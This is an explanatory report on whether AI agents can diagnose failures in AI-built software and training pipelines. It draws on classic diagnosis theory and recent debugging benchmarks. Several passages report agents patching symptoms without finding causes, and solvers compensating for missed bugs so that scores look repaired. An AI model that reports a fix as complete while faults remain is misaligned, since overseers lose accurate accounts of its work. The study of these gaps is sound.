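# Using AI systems to diagnose failures of AI-built systems

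## What does it mean to hand diagnosis to an AI?

To diagnose a software failure is to identify the fault that caused it and explain how. The person doing this could once ask the people who wrote the program. AI companies now use AI systems to write much of the code for their next AI systems and to run a growing share of the experiments used to develop them. When something in that process breaks, another AI system is an obvious candidate to find out why.

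In this report, a piece of software, a training pipeline or a model is "AI-built" if its design or code came mainly from an AI system, the "builder". The "diagnostician" is the person or machine that works out why the AI-built system failed.

Observers disagree about how new this is. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some expect fully automated AI research that people will struggle to understand and control, while others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Programmers have used tools to find faults for decades, but a conventional debugger shows a person the state of a program and leaves the reasoning to that person, who would now be handing it to an AI.

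### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, gave a useful account of that reasoning in a 1983 paper. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians debug electronic circuits. His paper sorted what skilled operators do into three levels. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, which the operator may have learned from experience, a colleague or written instructions. Knowledge-based behaviour starts when no procedure fits, and the operator has to set an explicit goal and work out what to do from a mental model of how the system functions.

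Riding a bicycle involves all three. Keeping your balance is a skill, and most riders couldn't tell you how they do it. When the chain comes off, you follow a rule by lifting it back onto the teeth and turning the pedals. But if the bicycle starts to click only on hills, and nothing you have learned fits the problem, you have to think about how the parts move. If the click stops when you coast, you suspect the pedals, cranks or chain. If it stops when you stand up, you suspect the saddle.

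Rasmussen illustrated the same boundary with a flowmeter on a pipe. An operator who keeps the needle at its set point is exercising skill. An operator who recalibrates the meter because it shows a certain reading with the valve closed is applying a rule. If the reading is still wrong after calibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to work out what physical condition could produce it, such as a leak in the pipe.

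On this account, rules record what worked before, so there is no rule for a failure nobody has met. People tend to keep looking for one anyway. Rasmussen quotes operators from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to Congress after the 1979 accident there. One had interpreted a gauge by the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew was still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when no one had written a procedure for what was happening. Machine learning has similar rules, such as lowering the learning rate when the training loss (the running measure of a model's error) rises sharply. That often works, but sometimes it only steadies the loss and leaves the real problem, corrupted data, in place.

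Rasmussen also studied recordings of people thinking aloud as they searched for faults in computer systems. They reasoned down from the system's purpose to what each part should be doing, and up from physical causes to what it was actually doing. A diagnostician needs both because a fault is only a fault relative to what somebody intended. Working out what was intended could be especially hard with AI-built systems, where a person may have supplied a short prompt and the AI chose everything else.

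### Five jobs that go by one name

"Debugging" can mean noticing that something has failed, localising the fault (naming the file, component or step that contains it), explaining how the fault caused the failure, repairing the fault, or confirming that the explanation is right. One person often does all five in an afternoon, so they are easy to confuse.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an incident that shows how noticing, localising and confirming a failure can be separate tasks. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which was easy to notice. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude localised the failure by working through the running jobs and testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated a single obscure debugging flag as the trigger. It then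 reproduced the crash reliably, which is a good part of confirmation, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two to three days of work.

Anthropic's account does not explain why the flag crashed the jobs. Nobody needed to know that to get the cluster running again, but someone checking whether the same upgrade had damaged anything else would very much need to. The engineers could also have restored the old version without locating the fault, which would have repaired the cluster without diagnosing the failure.

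In other cases, the hard part can be noticing the failure. A silent bug produces a wrong result while the checks look normal. For instance, if test questions leak into a model's training data, nothing crashes and the model's test score goes up.

Strictly, delegating diagnosis means having an AI locate the fault and explain what caused it. People already delegate many repairs. When Anthropic sorted interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, by their main purpose, fixing code made up 26% and writing it 25%. A model did the sorting by reading transcripts, and a session that ends in a working fix may not contain a real explanation of the fault. Confirming the diagnosis is more awkward to delegate. An AI can run tests of its own answer, as Claude did with the flag, but if it also decides that those tests are sufficient, people have delegated the final judgment as well as the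 investigation.

### How much AI now builds

The most detailed figures on AI-built work are those Anthropic has published about itself. The company reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025.

That 80% is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated code that no person typed. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. Even an accurate line count is weak evidence of who made the design decisions, and Anthropic itself warns that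 lines measure quantity over quality.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic set out to track how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the resulting index, which rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

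Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the measured areas reached AL5.

These ratings are less objective than a count of lines. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived them from internal work records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Still, the definition of "leads" matters most for diagnosis, because someone who supervises from a high-level prompt knows what they asked for but may know little about how the result works.

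There is little outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI assistance was behind much of the change. The speed-up may not extend to messier work. Readers also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on for its main conclusions. All of this concerns one company that sells the tool and uses it heavily, so 80% and 26% are not figures for software in general.

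### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what happens to people when machines take over most of a job. She was writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with the ones they could not think how to automate, including stepping in when something abnormal happens. In Rasmussen's terms, automation covers the rule-based work and leaves the knowledge-based work to people.

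The same change removes their practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and according to Bainbridge this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does little. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Simulators are of limited help because no one can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers can only teach general strategies and hope that they carry over. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most investment in training people, because they rarely need a person to step in.

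Bainbridge also noticed a problem with supervision. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this an impossible task, because someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them.

The paper about control rooms applies only partly to software. Her operators often had minutes or seconds, and she grants that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An engineer with a failed training run may have days. But the argument about practice does not depend on time pressure, and something like the problem it describes has turned up inside Anthropic. One employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That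 is only one person's remark, but Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows, and reviewing was one way engineers got to know code they had not written.

### Two positions

One response to Bainbridge is to have a machine do the diagnosis. The computers she had in mind carried out decisions that a designer had fully specified. A current language model can read through an unfamiliar codebase, propose causes for a failure and run experiments to test them, all at a scale no engineer could match. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Rasmussen had similarly noted that people can attend to only a few elements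 of a problem at once, and that they seldom pause in a line of reasoning to go back and develop another.

Anthropic has also tested something close to diagnostic judgement. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It then asked models to propose the next step without seeing how the session ended. A separate Claude, which could see the ending, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, to the human's choice in 64% of cases. Choosing moments where the human had gone wrong favoured the models. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that can suggest a better next step would be useful to a stuck engineer, but these results do not show that it can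 replace one.

People who accept all of this may still doubt that diagnosis can be delegated, first because an AI diagnostician may share the builder's errors, especially if the two are the same model. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But the company presents these as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result mostly concerns Claude reviewing human work and doesn't show how well Claude would catch its own mistakes.

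The other worry is that someone still has to judge whether the diagnosis is correct. Engineers who turn to an AI because they cannot find the cause themselves are poorly placed to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. This is the same impossible task that Bainbridge described.

A high success rate would not settle either worry. An AI that correctly explains nine failures in ten is a poor substitute for a human expert if the tenth is the one the builder could not see either. A much less accurate AI might still be usable where wrong explanations are easy to detect.

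## How does an AI diagnostician reach a cause?

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) distinguishes two ways of finding a fault. An experiential diagnostician relies on rules of thumb from past cases, such as which part is usually broken when a machine behaves in a certain way. A diagnostician who works from first principles has only a description of how the system should behave and an observation that conflicts with it, and uses them to work out which parts could be responsible. Rasmussen made a similar distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, but Reiter expressed the diagnostician's mental model of the system in logic.

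An AI diagnostician could be doing either. Reiter's account helps to tell which, because it spells out everything the first-principles method needs.

### Diagnosis from a model of the system

The method starts with a list of components, a description of how each one behaves when it works, and a record of how they connect. The description doesn't have to cover how a component can break. You assume that every component is working and predict what you should see. If the prediction contradicts what you observe, the components you used to make it form a conflict set, which means that at least one of them must be faulty.

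For example, a small training pipeline might have three parts. The loader reads 50,000 training records and sends a signal when it has delivered them all. The scheduler halves the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains) each time it gets that signal. The loss function calculates the model's error. In this example, everything else works, including the logs.

Two things look wrong. First, the learning rate halved after only 25,000 records. That could not have happened if the loader and scheduler were both working, so {loader, scheduler} is a conflict set. Second, a saved model has a loss of 0.9 on the first hundred records, when it should have a loss of 0.4. The loss depends on the loader, which fetches the records, and on the loss function, so {loader, loss} is also a conflict set.

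Reiter defined a diagnosis as a set of faulty components that contains at least one component from each conflict set, and would stop doing so if you removed any of its members. The set {loader} qualifies because the loader appears in both conflict sets. So does {scheduler, loss}, which takes one component from each. The set {loader, scheduler} does not, because the loader alone accounts for both conflicts. These sets are called minimal hitting sets, and Reiter proved that the minimal hitting sets of all the conflict sets are exactly the possible diagnoses, so the method finds every candidate if the description is right.

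*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), published the same year, showed how to rank the candidate diagnoses by probability. If each part of the pipeline is faulty 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that only the loader is faulty is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The probability that the scheduler and the loss function are both faulty while the loader works is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0024. If one of these two diagnoses is correct, there is a 95% chance that it is the loader alone, so it usually makes sense to look for one fault before looking for two.

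The result depends heavily on the scheduler and the loss function failing independently. If a single AI system wrote both from the same misreading of its instructions, they may well fail together. Suppose each still fails 5% of the time, but the loss function also fails in half of the cases where the scheduler fails. The loader's share then drops from 95% to about 66%.

### Choosing the next measurement

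The diagnostician now needs an observation that would differ between the two diagnoses. If only the loader is faulty, the scheduler was working properly, so it must have received the signal after 25,000 records. If the scheduler and the loss function are the faulty parts, the loader correctly sent its signal after 50,000 records. The diagnostician can therefore tell which diagnosis is right by counting the records the loader delivers before its signal. Checking the learning rate again would not help, because it would be the same under both diagnoses.

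De Kleer and Williams built a program for finding faults in circuits that made this choice by calculation. The program measured its uncertainty about the candidates by their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each one. Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when only one is left. For each available measurement, the program calculated the expected entropy afterwards, averaged over the possible results, and it chose the measurement with the lowest value. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of the two pipeline diagnoses is about 0.29 bits. Counting the records reduces it to zero, and checking the learning rate again leaves it at 0.29.

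The same calculation reproduces some habits of good engineers. Suppose several parts form a chain, each feeding the next, and a correct input produced a wrong output. If every part is equally likely to be faulty, the best place to measure is the middle. But when de Kleer and Williams made the first of their parts two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, the best place to measure moved to just after it.

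A measurement can create a new diagnosis as well as rule out old ones. Suppose the loader delivers 45,000 records before its signal, which neither diagnosis predicted. The loader is faulty, but its fault is too small to explain why the learning rate halved at 25,000, so the scheduler must be faulty as well. The set {loader, scheduler}, which was redundant before the measurement, is now the only diagnosis. Reiter proved that when a measurement creates a new diagnosis, the new one is always an old diagnosis with more components added.

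All of this assumes, as de Kleer and Williams state openly, that the description of the system is correct and that every discrepancy comes from a broken part. That suits a well-designed circuit with a bad chip. But software doesn't wear out, and a buggy program usually does exactly what its code specifies. If you derived your description from the code, it would contain the bug too, and you would never find a discrepancy. You need a separate account of the intended behaviour, such as a specification, a set of tests or somebody's memory, and for an AI-built pipeline nobody may have written one.

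### How an agent works through the same problem

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Given the broken pipeline, it would typically read the symptom, search the code, form a hypothesis, run a test, make an edit and run the program again. Developers often prescribe a similar order. The instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) require an agent to reproduce the failure and then trace backwards from the symptom to the line where the program's state first becomes wrong. The agent may not edit anything until it can explain the whole chain from cause to symptom, and it may not patch the symptom, for instance by catching an error and ignoring it.

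Reading the symptom corresponds to making an observation in Reiter's account, where an observation shows that something is wrong only if it contradicts a prediction. The agent usually has no separate description of how the system should behave, so it has to form its expectations from the bug report, function names, comments and its knowledge of similar programs. If nothing in the pipeline records that the learning rate should halve once per full pass through the data, a halving at 25,000 records may look normal to the agent.

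An AI agent searches the code instead of finding conflict sets. It could trace every component that the wrong value depended on, but more commonly it searches for a phrase like "learning rate" and reads what comes up. That search would lead straight to the scheduler, and the agent would reach the loader only if it followed the signal back to its source. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues. It found that an agent's choice of files was too coarse to separate successful runs from failed ones, while its choice of functions within those files was more informative.

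Some agents write out a list of candidate causes, though most don't. In the system described in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026), a model receives the bug report and the code segments that passed an earlier filter. For each segment, it writes a hypothesis about the root cause and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other agents then follow the function calls from those segments to check whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. Of these systems, this one comes closest to the classical candidate list, but its list may be incomplete, because if the filter removed the loader, no hypothesis will include it. Writing one hypothesis per segment also makes it hard to represent a joint fault like {scheduler, loss}. The confidence scores are the model's informal estimates, whereas de Kleer and Williams calculated theirs from failure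 rates.

An agent takes measurements by running tests. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that inserts probes into a program to record what happens as it runs. One agent reads the trace, along with a record of earlier failed repairs, and proposes both a repair and where to put the next probes. The system therefore uses each measurement to choose the next, but it relies on the model's judgement and doesn't calculate which probe would best divide the candidate causes. It might choose a useful probe, such as counting the loader's records, or repeat an earlier one, such as printing the learning rate.

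Agents may also skip the measurement. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) gave agents short faulty programs and let them run small test scripts or use an interactive debugger to step through the program and inspect its variables. On the harder versions of the programs, agents free to choose used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs, and otherwise ran scripts or answered from reading the code. Reading was mostly enough for programs this easy, and telling agents to gather evidence first raised accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points while using 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

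The classical account stops at a diagnosis, so it doesn't include the final steps of editing and rerunning. With these steps, an agent can also skip the diagnosis. For example, it could rewrite the scheduler to ignore the loader's signal and halve the learning rate every 50,000 records. The learning rate would then look right, but the loader would keep skipping half of the data.

### Fixing without finding

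*RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on naming, locating and repairing an error as separate tasks. The errors were planted in code files from GitHub projects in eight programming languages. The models had to identify the type of error from a list, give the line or lines where it occurred, and supply a correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best overall, named the type of a syntax error 54% of the time but gave the right line only 11% of the time. For logic errors, the figures were 51% and 7%.

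After reading a sample of the answers, Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were better at producing plausible fixes than at locating the errors. The models also tended to report nonexistent errors and to "correct" code that was already right.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixes for syntax errors worked about 10% of the time, slightly less often than it found the right line. A reader who judged the fixes by how plausible they looked would have badly overestimated how many were correct. However, the format may have understated the models' ability, because each correction had to refer to a line number. A model that had the right idea but gave the wrong line would probably have failed at both finding the error and fixing it.

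Multiple faults were much harder to locate. When a file contained two to four faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet located at least one in 25% of cases and all of them in 0.1%. It is easy to stop after finding one fault if you expect only one, but a diagnosis like {scheduler, loss} requires finding both.

These models are now old and had to answer without running anything, so their low scores are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between a convincing repair and a correct account of the fault is more likely to last, because a model can learn what repairs generally look like without learning how a particular program works.

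### Derivation or familiar patterns?

An agent that correctly identifies the loader as the cause may have reasoned from how the pipeline fits together, or it may have seen many pipelines with broken loaders in its training data, and its answer would be the same either way.

An AI diagnostician can reasonably use familiar patterns. Reiter didn't deny the importance of expert experience, and the failure rates that de Kleer and Williams used are a summary of past cases. An agent that guesses from experience, then runs a test that could prove the guess wrong, might do very well. But if a fault resembles nothing in its experience, the true cause may never get onto its list of suspects, and testing the causes already on the list won't add it. In the classical method, every component in a conflict set is a suspect, even if no component of that kind has ever failed.

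One way to tell the two apart is to change how a program looks without changing what it does. A diagnostician that reasons from the program's behaviour should still find the same fault. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tried this with ten models and about 750,000 tasks. They planted simple one-line faults in Python and Java programs and asked each model to find them. Whenever a model found the fault, they rewrote the program without affecting its behaviour and asked it again.

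In one example, the researchers planted a fault in a program that solves a chess puzzle in which no two queens may attack each other. A loop that checks one of the diagonals stopped a row too early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the fault. The researchers then gave a function and a variable misleading names and added a misleading comment, and the model identified a harmless line that stores finished solutions as the cause.

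In 78% of cases across all the tests, the models failed to find a fault they had previously found. Dead code, which never runs, did more damage than misleading comments, which did more than misleading variable names. In Java, just changing the order of the functions cut accuracy by 83%. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last.

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the rewriting. Haroon and colleagues retested only faults that a model had already found, and some of those successes will have been lucky. A model that finds a fault half the time will miss it half the time on a second attempt, even if the program is unchanged. It may also be reasonable for a model to trust comments, since they are among the few records of what a programmer intended, and a false one would mislead plenty of people too. Being misled by dead code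 or the order of the functions is harder to excuse, because neither has any bearing on the fault.

### Stronger models, rewritten code

Daxerer and colleagues repeated this kind of test in October 2026 with agents based on three newer models, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and rewrote the faulty programs in five ways. Working only from the exercise and the code, the agents located 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs and 96.7% to 99.9% in the rewritten ones.

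Renaming variables and adding dead code barely affected these agents. Restructuring loops and wrapping conditions in double negatives lowered their scores by up to 3.8 percentage points. In most of the new mistakes, the agents blamed a double negative that looked odd but was harmless. This is what you would expect if they rely partly on what bugs usually look like. Running the program helped. When the researchers told the agents to gather evidence before answering, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made about 60% fewer errors on the rewritten programs.

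Better AI models surely explain part of the improvement, but the test was also easier. Haroon and colleagues used programs of at least 50 lines, while a typical LeetCode solution in the newer experiment had between 8 and 19 lines, depending on difficulty. The exercises were also public before July 2024 and came from a collection intended for training code models. An agent that recognises an exercise can recall the standard solution and look for the line that differs. This would still be diagnosis from a model of the system, in Reiter's sense, but the model would come from memory. It wouldn't work on a company's own training pipeline, which has no standard solution to recall.

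In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, using 54 real issues from whole code repositories. They tried four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop). To allow for luck, they ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and 20 times on rewritten versions of it. Some of the rewrites added decoys in the form of dead code containing words from the bug report, so that an agent searching for those words would find it.

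The agents' average repair rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points after the rewriting. The drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Costs rose by as much as 22.9%, even in some cases where the repair rate hardly changed. The effect was mostly confined to a small number of issues, and it varied with the scaffold as well as the model. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models in one scaffold and the most affected in the other. The researchers also had to limit the number of decoys, because agents that found too many often noticed the tampering and restored the original code.

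That study measured repairs, so it doesn't directly show whether the agents understood the causes. It does suggest that agents working on real repositories are affected by appearances far less than the 78% figure implies, though still affected. Mahmud and colleagues chose their rewrites at random and regard the losses as a lower bound, since a deliberate search for damaging rewrites would find worse ones.

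The most harmful kind of rewrite also varies between models. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) used rewritten Java code to test five models specially trained for program repair. Daxerer and colleagues report that renaming local variables caused the largest performance drops in that study but made little difference to their own agents.

Passing these tests rules out only the crudest kind of pattern matching, in which a model depends on the text of the program. A model could learn to recognise a premature end-of-data signal whatever the variables are called, without being able to tell whether that signal matters in the program at hand. A better test would change how the program works while keeping it looking nearly the same. For example, a tester could alter a line of the scheduler so that it counts records itself instead of waiting for the loader. The early halving of the learning rate would then have to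 come from a fault in the scheduler. An agent that reasoned from the structure of the pipeline would change its diagnosis, while one that had learned to associate early halving with broken loaders would probably still blame the loader.

It would also help to ask the agent for a prediction before each measurement. If it thinks the loader alone is at fault, it should be able to work out that the signal will come after 25,000 records.

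## How well do current models debug unfamiliar machine-learning code?

Machine-learning code is often harder to judge than a solution to a LeetCode exercise, whose output anyone can check against the right answer. A training pipeline with a serious fault can run to the end without an error message and produce a model that is only somewhat worse than it should be. An engineer new to the pipeline may not know how good the model ought to be.

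Older tests of this kind of debugging include MLDebugging (2025), which covered code that combines several software libraries. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, point out that people had to write or verify every task in such tests by hand, which limits the tests' size and makes it hard to vary their difficulty. The researchers had an AI agent plant the faults instead.

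### Breaking a working pipeline

The test starts from 22 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. Each competition comes with data and a scoring script but no other code, so Wu and colleagues first built a working repository for each, with separate modules for tasks such as loading data, training the model and writing predictions.

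An AI agent called the injector then explored each repository and introduced faults wherever they seemed to fit, without a list to choose from. Automatic checks accepted its changes only if the pipeline crashed or scored clearly worse, which usually meant a drop of more than three standard deviations between runs. If the changes did too little damage, the injector got feedback and could try again up to five times.

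A second procedure, the oracle, identified which of the agent's dozens of changes affected the test score. It undid the changes cumulatively until the score returned to normal, then applied each change by itself to the clean repository and measured the damage. Of the 364 changes in the first set, 97 made no real difference to the score. Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these and saved versions of each repository with ten, five and one of the harmful bugs left in. For a fourth version, they roughly doubled the size of each repository and planted between 23 and 60 bugs in it.

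The solver, the agent under test, gets the broken repository, a description of the competition and a shell in which it can run any command. It also gets the score the clean repository achieved, which is very useful. It doesn't see the clean code, a list of the bugs or the output of earlier runs, so it has to run the pipeline to find out what goes wrong.

One run shows how much a target score can help. Wu and colleagues had trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar debugging tasks. They gave it a repository for predicting who wrote a piece of text, with ten bugs in the code. The model edited eight files at once and ran the pipeline. The log loss, a measure of error, was 0.4289, against a target of 0.4156. The model reasoned that the gap probably meant more bugs, kept looking, and had fixed all ten after 20 turns. Without the target, 0.4289 might have looked like a good result. People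 who debug a new training pipeline often have no target, because no working version has ever existed.

### What counts as a repair

A repository counts as fully repaired if it meets three conditions:

1. Its score is at least 99% as good as the clean repository's score.
2. The program still runs the modules that contained the bugs. This stops a solver from writing a new pipeline that goes around them.
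3. An AI judge, which has the original code and a description of each bug, finds that the solver genuinely fixed every one and didn't just hide the symptoms.

The third condition comes closest to testing diagnosis, but it doesn't require an explanation. A solver can delete a suspicious line without knowing what harm it did. Each solver also assesses its own work when it finishes, but this assessment doesn't affect its grade. The test therefore measures how well solvers locate and repair faults, but only partly whether they notice them, since every solver knows from the start that something is broken.

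### One bug and many

The table shows results for the two strongest models in the test, with 22 repositories at each level. Score recovery is the score after the repair as a percentage of the clean repository's score, capped at 100% and averaged over the repositories.

| Model | Bugs per repository | Repositories fully repaired | Average score recovery | Individual bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
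| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23–60 | 9.1% | 77.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 27.3% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 31.8% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23–60 | 0.0% | 64.3% | 86.3% |

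Both models nearly always repair repositories that have one bug, but this ability is new. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, repaired 27% of these repositories. Sonnet 5, released in June, repaired 64%, and Sonnet 5.5, released in September, repaired 91%.

The steep fall after that is mostly a result of all-or-nothing grading, because each additional bug gives the model another chance to fail the whole repository. Opus 5.5 fixed about 81% of the individual bugs in the ten-bug repositories, a slightly smaller share than in the five-bug ones. If it had an independent 81% chance of fixing each bug, it would fix all ten in 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, of the repositories, which is close to the actual 13.6%.

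In the largest repositories, Opus 5.5 fixed 55% of the bugs and completely repaired 2 of the 22 repositories. If its successes were independent, that rate would almost never produce a complete repair, so they must have clustered in a few repositories. Sonnet 5.5 fixed far more bugs at this level but still left an average of six or seven in each repository, so it completely repaired none.

With only 22 repositories and one attempt at each, small differences mean little. For example, Sonnet 5.5's apparently better performance with ten bugs than with five comes from a single repository.

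Wu and colleagues also compared eight public coding benchmarks to see what makes one harder than another. The size of the required change, meaning the number of files, places and lines it touches, accounted on its own for 76% of the variation in average solve rates. The size of the codebase accounted for about 5%. This result fits the table, although eight benchmarks is a small sample and some of them involve writing new programs. A large unfamiliar codebase may be a smaller obstacle to these models than a failure with causes in many places.

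### When the score recovers and the bugs remain

Opus 5.5 recovered an average of 92.2% of the score in the ten-bug repositories but fully repaired 13.6% of them. The gap is partly due to the fact that a broken pipeline usually scores well above zero before any bugs are fixed. On the author-prediction task, for example, the untrained version of Qwen3.5-9B fixed none of the ten bugs and still recovered 60% of the score.

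Opus 5.5 brought the score back to at least 99% of its clean level in 14 of the 22 ten-bug repositories (64%). It fully repaired 3 of those 14, and its repairs to the other 11 were incomplete.

According to Wu and colleagues, strong models make up for bugs they have missed by improving other parts of the pipeline. One of the planted bugs made a model learn from only every fourth document in its training data. A solver could recover the lost accuracy by choosing a better model, without noticing that three quarters of the data was missing. Opus 5.5's version of the repository outranked the clean original in 10 of the 22 ten-bug tasks, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5 fixed every bug. A solver can also find the two or three worst bugs and get close enough to the target that the remaining bugs are no longer apparent.

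This can't easily happen with a single bug, because the score usually doesn't recover until the solver fixes it. The two measures agreed in the one-bug repositories.

A larger experiment on 190 other repositories, with ten separate edits planted in each, found a smaller gap. Claude Opus 5 recovered the score in 69% of the repositories and fixed the bugs that mattered in 53%. But an AI reviewer judged each repair as a whole, which is probably more lenient than judging every bug separately.

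The score can also make a repair look worse than it is. In the largest repositories, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86% of the bugs and recovered 64% of the score, while Opus 5.5 fixed 55% and recovered 78%. Judged by score alone, Opus 5.5 would look like the better debugger, even though it fixed fewer bugs. You therefore can't use a recovered score to tell how many bugs remain.

If a company only wants good predictions, an undiscovered bug that doesn't make them worse may not matter. The bug matters more if the company will use the same code to train its next model on different data, where nobody has found a way to compensate for it.

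### Bugs that leave the checks looking normal

Kaggle keeps the answers to its test data secret, so a pipeline measures its progress on a validation set, a portion of the labelled data that it holds back from training. Wu and colleagues call a bug silent if it leaves the validation score intact but damages the predictions for the test data. In one case, an off-by-one error in the label numbering left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the test score to 0.017.

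For example, suppose a competition numbers its classes from 1 to 7, while the training code numbers them from 0 to 6, as programs often do. The code has to subtract one from each label before training and add one to each prediction before it writes the submission file. If a bug removes the second step, the pipeline submits class 2 whenever the model predicts class 3.

The pipeline calculates its validation score before that step, while predictions and labels still use the same internal numbering, so the score stays at 0.953. In the submission file, every prediction that was correct is now wrong. The only predictions that match the answers are those where the model had originally guessed one class too high, which would explain a score slightly above zero.

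A solver that ran this pipeline would see a validation score suggesting that the model works. Reiter's method needs a contradiction to start from, so the solver would have to create one. It could run the validation examples through the final step as well and score the resulting file, which would reveal the fault immediately. It could also read the output code and check whether it does what the competition requires. Both approaches require examining a part of the program that has shown no sign of a fault.

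Two runs on another repository, which detects insults in online comments, show the difference. Its only bug added random noise to the test predictions just before submission. The untrained Qwen model mistook the tiny gap between the validation score (0.804) and the target (0.809) for the symptom. It spent 43 turns adjusting how the program converts words into numbers, and finished without opening the file that contained the bug. The trained version read the submission code, removed the noise by its sixth turn and restored the score. It also made an unnecessary change to the training code, which happened to do no harm.

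Wu and colleagues examined ten models' repairs bug by bug, and all ten models fixed silent bugs much less often than visible ones. For most models, the hardest bugs were in the code that formats and writes the output, where a validation score is least likely to expose them. Sonnet 5 fixed 19% of these bugs, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 69% and Opus 5.5 fixed 76%. The newer models are better at this but still miss about a quarter or more of them.

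### Bugs that look like honest mistakes

Claude Opus 5 rated every planted bug from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have made it by accident. A bug rated 1 is obvious sabotage, such as code that depends on an invented fact about the dataset. All ten models had their lowest fix rates on bugs rated 4 or 5.

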